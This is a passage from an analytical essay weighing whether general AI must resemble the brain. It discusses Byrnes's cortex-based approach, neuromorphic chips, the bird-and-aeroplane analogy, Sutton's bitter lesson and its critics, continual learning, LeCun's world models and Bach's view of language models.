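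Byrnes had what he called a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already vaguely understood the neocortex and would turn that understanding into general AI within perhaps a few decades. He acknowledged that many neuroscientists who knew far more than he did expected understanding the brain to take centuries.

### What anyone has built this way

A few working systems are based on theories of the cortex. In 2017 the company Vicarious published a vision program, based partly on the visual cortex, that solved about two-thirds of one type of CAPTCHA, a test that asked website visitors to read distorted letters in order to keep out bots. It needed far fewer training examples than a conventional network. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of work by the inventor Jeff Hawkins, has built Monty, a program based on the theory that the cortex consists of many similar units that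 each learn models of whole objects. Monty recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them. Both programs learn quickly but can do only a very narrow range of tasks.

DeepMind's Dreamer is closer to Byrnes's outline. It learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the results of its actions, and learns from the rewards it predicts. It learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But its designers drew mainly on earlier work in reinforcement learning, and it trains by backpropagation, so it resembles the cortex loosely at best.

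None of these comes close to the range of a language model. In 2025 Byrnes still argued that language models would fall short and that a more brain-like method would overtake them. That could happen, and it might happen suddenly if the missing method is simple. As of late 2026, though, nobody has demonstrated a general system built this way. His approach is still a better candidate than emulation because it doesn't require scanning a brain first.

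His argument also allows for routes other than his own. If only the useful function matters, a programmer can use any method that produces it, including one that takes nothing from neuroscience. AlphaZero, for example, judges chess positions extremely well without doing it the way a grandmaster does. The cortex is a good place to look for a method of learning, but it doesn't follow from Byrnes's reasoning that someone looking there will find one before someone looking elsewhere.

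### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's hardware. Ordinary chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while neuromorphic chips keep memory next to each artificial neuron. In most designs, a neuron does work only when a spike arrives. Intel says its chips can do some tasks with a hundredth of the energy that ordinary processors need. Its Hala Point system, built in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. Seventy-five of these systems would have as many neurons as a human brain and draw up to 195 kilowatts, nearly 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, though they can also run faster than a brain.

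Byrnes sees no sign that such chips will matter for general AI. He estimates that the electricity for a computer using about 10,000 times as much power as a brain would cost about as much as a minimum-wage worker. That computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. He also suggests that the brain's algorithms may be poorly suited to spiking neurons, and that brains evolved to use spikes because no alternative was available.

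One reader replied that a robot with a human-level mind on board would eventually need something like neuromorphic hardware, because it can't carry a server farm. That seems fair for robots, but the same reader expected the first general AI to run on ordinary chips.

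## The arguments over whether general AI must resemble the brain

Neither emulation nor Byrnes's plan has produced a general system, but many researchers still think general AI will need something the brain has and current machines lack. People often confuse three claims about this. One is that the first general AI *must* be brain-like, because nothing else could work. Another is a forecast that people *will probably* manage to build a brain-like one first. The last is advice that they *should*.

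If general AI must resemble the brain, then the first general AI will resemble it, provided somebody builds one. But a brain-like system could also come first without the resemblance being necessary, for example because it attracted the most money. Researchers might have good reason to imitate the brain even if a different kind of system comes first. One reason, given in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), is that machines that learned as people do would help psychologists test theories about the human mind.

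### The only known example

The simplest argument for following the brain is that it is the only thing anyone knows to be generally intelligent, and a design that works is safer than one that might not. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, a 2024 draft essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2020, calls it "silly" to ignore the brain. It lists DeepMind and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun as supporters of this view.

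The brain's existence shows that general intelligence is possible and that brain-like machinery is one way to get it, but not whether there are other ways. In 1780, every animal known to fly under its own power flapped its wings, yet three years later a wingless hot-air balloon carried two men over Paris.

A single example also can't show which of its features matter. The brain consists of cells, runs on sugar, needs sleep, sends spikes and never stops learning, and presumably some of that is irrelevant. The 2024 essay lists three things to leave out: specialised equipment such as face recognition, the tricks evolution used to save energy, and the complexity that learning produces. The list seems sensible, but drawing it up requires some theory of what intelligence needs, and a designer with a better theory would need the brain less. The essay is largely consistent with this, since it describes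 the brain as a "proof of existence" rather than a template and warns against blind copying.

The remaining forecast is that general AI will be a large, fairly uniform mass of neural networks that learns mostly by prediction, with some instruction and a little reward. This may well be right, but language models already fit most of that description, so the forecast is too coarse to help anyone decide what to build next.

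The first premise is also getting weaker. The same essay calls agents built on language models a "proto-AGI". Engineers can also use a second system with broad abilities as a guide, even if it is incomplete, and it is much easier to copy, alter and rerun than a brain.

### Aeroplanes don't flap

Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to a flying machine, and people who doubt that AI must resemble the brain often use the same comparison. Birds and aeroplanes fly by different means. If intelligence, like flight, is something a system does, it too might be achieved by different means. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain.

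The pioneers of flight copied some features of birds but not others. Otto Lilienthal, who flew gliders in the 1890s, studied storks and measured how much lift he could get from wings curved like a bird's. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards and concluded that they kept their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings too. But a bird flaps its wings for both lift and thrust, while the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. They chose the shape of the wings by testing models in a wind tunnel.

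Orville Wright later said that learning to fly from a bird was like learning magic from a magician, because you can see the trick only once you know what to look for. Similarly, researchers understood the dopamine recordings only after they had developed computer learning methods that use prediction errors.

*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* instead uses the comparison between birds and aeroplanes to argue that general AI will share its basic principles with the brain. Birds and aeroplanes both depend on lift, weight, drag and thrust, and engineers had to understand these before they could design a good aircraft. The conclusion about AI may be true, but lift and drag come from the physics of air and affect everything that flies on wings. If intelligence has principles like that, any successful design will follow them, whether or not its designer has studied the brain.

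A bigger weakness of the analogy is that an aeroplane beats a bird at only a few things. It can't land on a twig, find its own food or raise young. That makes it a good comparison for Deep Blue but a poor one for general AI, which by definition has to do nearly everything people can. A machine that could do everything a pigeon does might resemble a pigeon much more than an aeroplane does.

Some functions also seem to have few good solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses light onto a retina. Insects see with compound eyes instead, but much less sharply. Nobody knows whether general intelligence has many solutions, like crossing an ocean, which ships, birds and aircraft all do, or few, like seeing sharply. So the flight analogy gives a good reason to doubt that general AI must resemble the brain, but doesn't refute it.

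### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against modelling AI on ourselves is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which uses chess as its first example. Sutton argues that search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper, because they can use as much of it as is available. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls. He concludes that general methods outperform those built on human knowledge in the long run.

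He finds the same pattern in four fields. In chess, massive search beat methods based on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with learning added to search. In speech recognition, starting with a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges.

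Sutton's lesson is that AI researchers shouldn't build in "how we think we think", meaning the ideas people have about their own reasoning. AI can still resemble the brain in other ways. He wants machines that can discover things as we do, without being given what we've already discovered. That rules out copying a grandmaster's rules into a program, but not copying how a grandmaster or a rat learns. The 2024 essay suggests that human intelligence may itself be an example of the lesson. Babies are born with fewer ready-made skills than foals but a greater ability to learn new ones. A foal can walk within about an hour of birth, while a baby takes around a year.

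The science writer Michael Nielsen thinks Deep Blue is a poor example for Sutton's purpose because its evaluation function contained so much expert knowledge. He calls the machine a hybrid of search and knowledge. For example, if a rook was stuck behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon move out of the way, the rook got about half the credit it would have had on an unblocked file. Deep Blue's builders considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

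Nielsen also objects to Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, because "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. In chess it meant the 20 years between Deep Blue's win and AlphaZero's. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and some arithmetic supports his guess. The fastest supercomputer of that year could do a little over a trillion operations a second, enough for AlphaZero's network to evaluate fewer than a thousand positions a second. At that rate, generating its 44 million training games would have taken well over a century if they averaged 100 plies, so hiring a grandmaster to help was the right choice for anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov in the 1990s.

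His remaining examples come from outside games. Some calculations in particle physics are nearly impossible for a neural network unless its designers build in the symmetries of the problem. Human insight into algorithms has done more than faster chips to improve the factoring of large numbers. Nobody makes an operating system by training a network to behave like one. Language models can now write such software, but they write it as ordinary code.

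Nielsen concludes that the lesson is only a useful rule of thumb. Sutton doesn't claim much more for it. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was an observation about 70 years of AI research and need not hold for the next 70.

### Are language models an example of it?

Many people took the bitter lesson as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton has become one of the best-known critics of those models. In the same interview he said that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. They have no goal in the world, so ordinary use gives them no feedback on whether they said the right thing. A surprising turn in a conversation doesn't change them.

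Patel replied that a model trained to solve mathematics problems does have a goal, and that imitating people could give it a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted the point about mathematics but called it a special case, closer to planning with known rules than to finding out how the world works. He also agreed that starting with human knowledge is possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start that way get attached to it and lose to those who don't.

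The results in Go support him, since AlphaGo learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without any. The results in mathematics so far don't, since AlphaProof started from human writing and proofs, and nobody has beaten language models at research mathematics with a system that started without human data.

By 2026 Sutton's verdict was more balanced. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but will eventually be held back by the finite supply of human text. He described them as a scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he said at MIT that we would have to see whether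 something else eventually supersedes them.

His own candidate is a design called OaK, in which an agent sets itself small problems, learns to solve them and uses what it has learned to plan, much like a baby trying out what each toy does. He admitted at MIT that he couldn't show any large-scale examples, because OaK needs a reliable way to keep learning, which the field doesn't have yet.

Sutton says animals are a source of inspiration for this work but not a constraint on it, so he does not claim that general AI must resemble the brain. Yet he also told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, so he clearly expects the successful design to learn more like animals do.

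### The missing ingredient

Sutton's complaint is one version of an argument that several critics make:

1. General AI needs a certain ability, such as learning on the job.
2. Today's systems lack it, and making them bigger won't supply it.
3. Brains have it.
4. So general AI will have to get it the way brains do.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, since a system could acquire the ability by a method no brain uses. The earlier premises still matter, because if they're right, the present approach will fall short even if the solution doesn't resemble the brain.

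Some of these arguments are less convincing now than when they were made. Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for general AI, which would need to be adaptable and creative, among other things. One of the examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached a very high level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. At first it could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it knew, whereas even weak human players cope with a new map. That was a fair criticism of AlphaStar, but it is hard to extend to later systems that also rely on deep neural networks, such as GPT-6 Astra, which scored nearly perfectly on unfamiliar puzzles, and the systems that found new proofs in 2026.

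Continued learning is a stronger case. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed. When the world changes, engineers have to collect new data and retrain them, so the engineers do most of the learning about how to learn. The paper proposes a system with three parts. One learns by observing, as babies do when they become attuned to the sounds of their own language. Another learns by acting, as babies do when they learn to walk. The third, a controller, decides when to use each.

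These replies only partly answer the argument. Saved notes may be enough for a model to remember a colleague's name, but perhaps not for it to learn a new trade. The software company Cursor updates the weights of its code-completion model using data from its users. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to work on this problem, accepts that as continual learning but points out that Cursor combines data from many users before each update. Individual users can't teach a private copy something of their own that way. Updating a model on one example at a time also makes it forget more of what it has already learned.

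Sutton thinks the forgetting can be fixed. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change when the network learns something new, and regularly add new units with random weights to keep the network flexible. He and Javed presented these as improvements to backpropagation. If they work, adjusting a method that the brain probably doesn't use would be enough to address the most brain-like item on the critics' list.

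### Does a machine need to have seen the world?

LeCun's main complaint is that language models don't understand the physical world. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state, which allows a machine to plan. LeCun thinks almost no current AI agents can predict what their actions will do, and he told his audience that it was "complete BS" to hope to reach human-level intelligence with language models.

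He supports this with a calculation reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on the Chinese news site 新浪网. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. By that age, a child has therefore taken in at least as much data through the eyes alone as the model does in training.

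It's doubtful that bytes are the right thing to count, because most of what the eyes send is nearly the same as what they sent a moment before. The 2024 essay points out that showing a model a picture of text instead of the text itself would multiply the bytes without adding anything useful. It also cites Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and still grew up to be intelligent. By LeCun's figures, though, she had already taken in more than 40 terabytes by then. People blind from birth are a better counterexample, since they receive nothing through the optic nerve and are as generally intelligent as anyone else. But they still touch things and move around, so their case doesn't show that a mind could do without the physical world.

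LeCun's calculation also counts against another popular version of the argument, in which the brain's advantage is learning from very little data. If a child takes in 115 terabytes by the age of four, the brain learns from few words but a lot of other data. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 LeCun repeated his point that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while fully self-driving cars still don't exist. But a 17-year-old learner has already spent more than 80,000 waking hours finding out how objects move.

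In the same speech LeCun granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are easier to predict. Part of their success may have a simpler explanation, since an agent writing software can often run the program instead of predicting the result. A robot carrying a tray of glasses can't test its movements this way without risking breaking the glasses. This suggests that the lack of a good world model will matter most where mistakes do serious damage. How much it matters for general AI depends on whether driving and housework count among the *mental* tasks that people can do.

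Brains are not the only things that have world models. By LeCun's definition, the rules of chess gave Deep Blue a perfect one, and MuZero learned its own. Sutton and Javed reply that no system yet learns a model made of its own abstractions, such as "fly to another city", and plans with them. That seems to be a real gap in what machines can do, but how it will be filled remains open.

LeCun's alternative is still at an early stage. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers by researchers close to him supported the approach theoretically in May but found current models brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026) describes a late-October study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who report that a small model with the right training data represented the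 world better than a language model 660 times its size. If that result holds up, it is good evidence that the kind of data matters more than size, though it doesn't address whether the design has to be brain-like. LeCun said in April that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path.

### Human patterns, learned from human text

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach instead believes that language models work by reproducing patterns of human thought. The models pick up these patterns, which nobody designed into them, from text that people wrote while explaining, arguing, planning and changing their minds. A network that gets good enough at continuing such text will have learned some of the habits of mind of the people who wrote it.

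If Bach is right, the first general AI may well be brain-like in one sense even though its designers ignored the brain. It would then be true that general AI will probably resemble the brain, but this wouldn't show that it should, because copying the brain's machinery would have been unnecessary. Sutton accepts much of the same description but draws the opposite conclusion. He says the problem with language models is precisely that they imitate beings who understand the world.

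Maia is good evidence that training data can make a machine behave like a person, since Leela used much the same kind of network but plays quite differently. But Maia does not search through possible moves, so a network can reproduce the results of a person's thinking without doing the thinking itself. The same may be true of language models. In Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row games, the look-ahead that the models wrote out had little influence on the moves they chose.

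Bach's claim is hard to test if every success is credited to human patterns, but some results would count against it. One test would be to replace the worked reasoning in a model's training text with the same amount of other material, such as tables and lists. If the model still reasoned just as well, the human patterns can't have contributed much to its reasoning. Another would be to follow a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. If its reasoning became less and less like ours while its range of abilities kept growing, imitation would explain how the model got started but not how it became general. The clearest counterexample would be a system that became general without learning from anything people had made, as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without human games, but nobody has built such a system.
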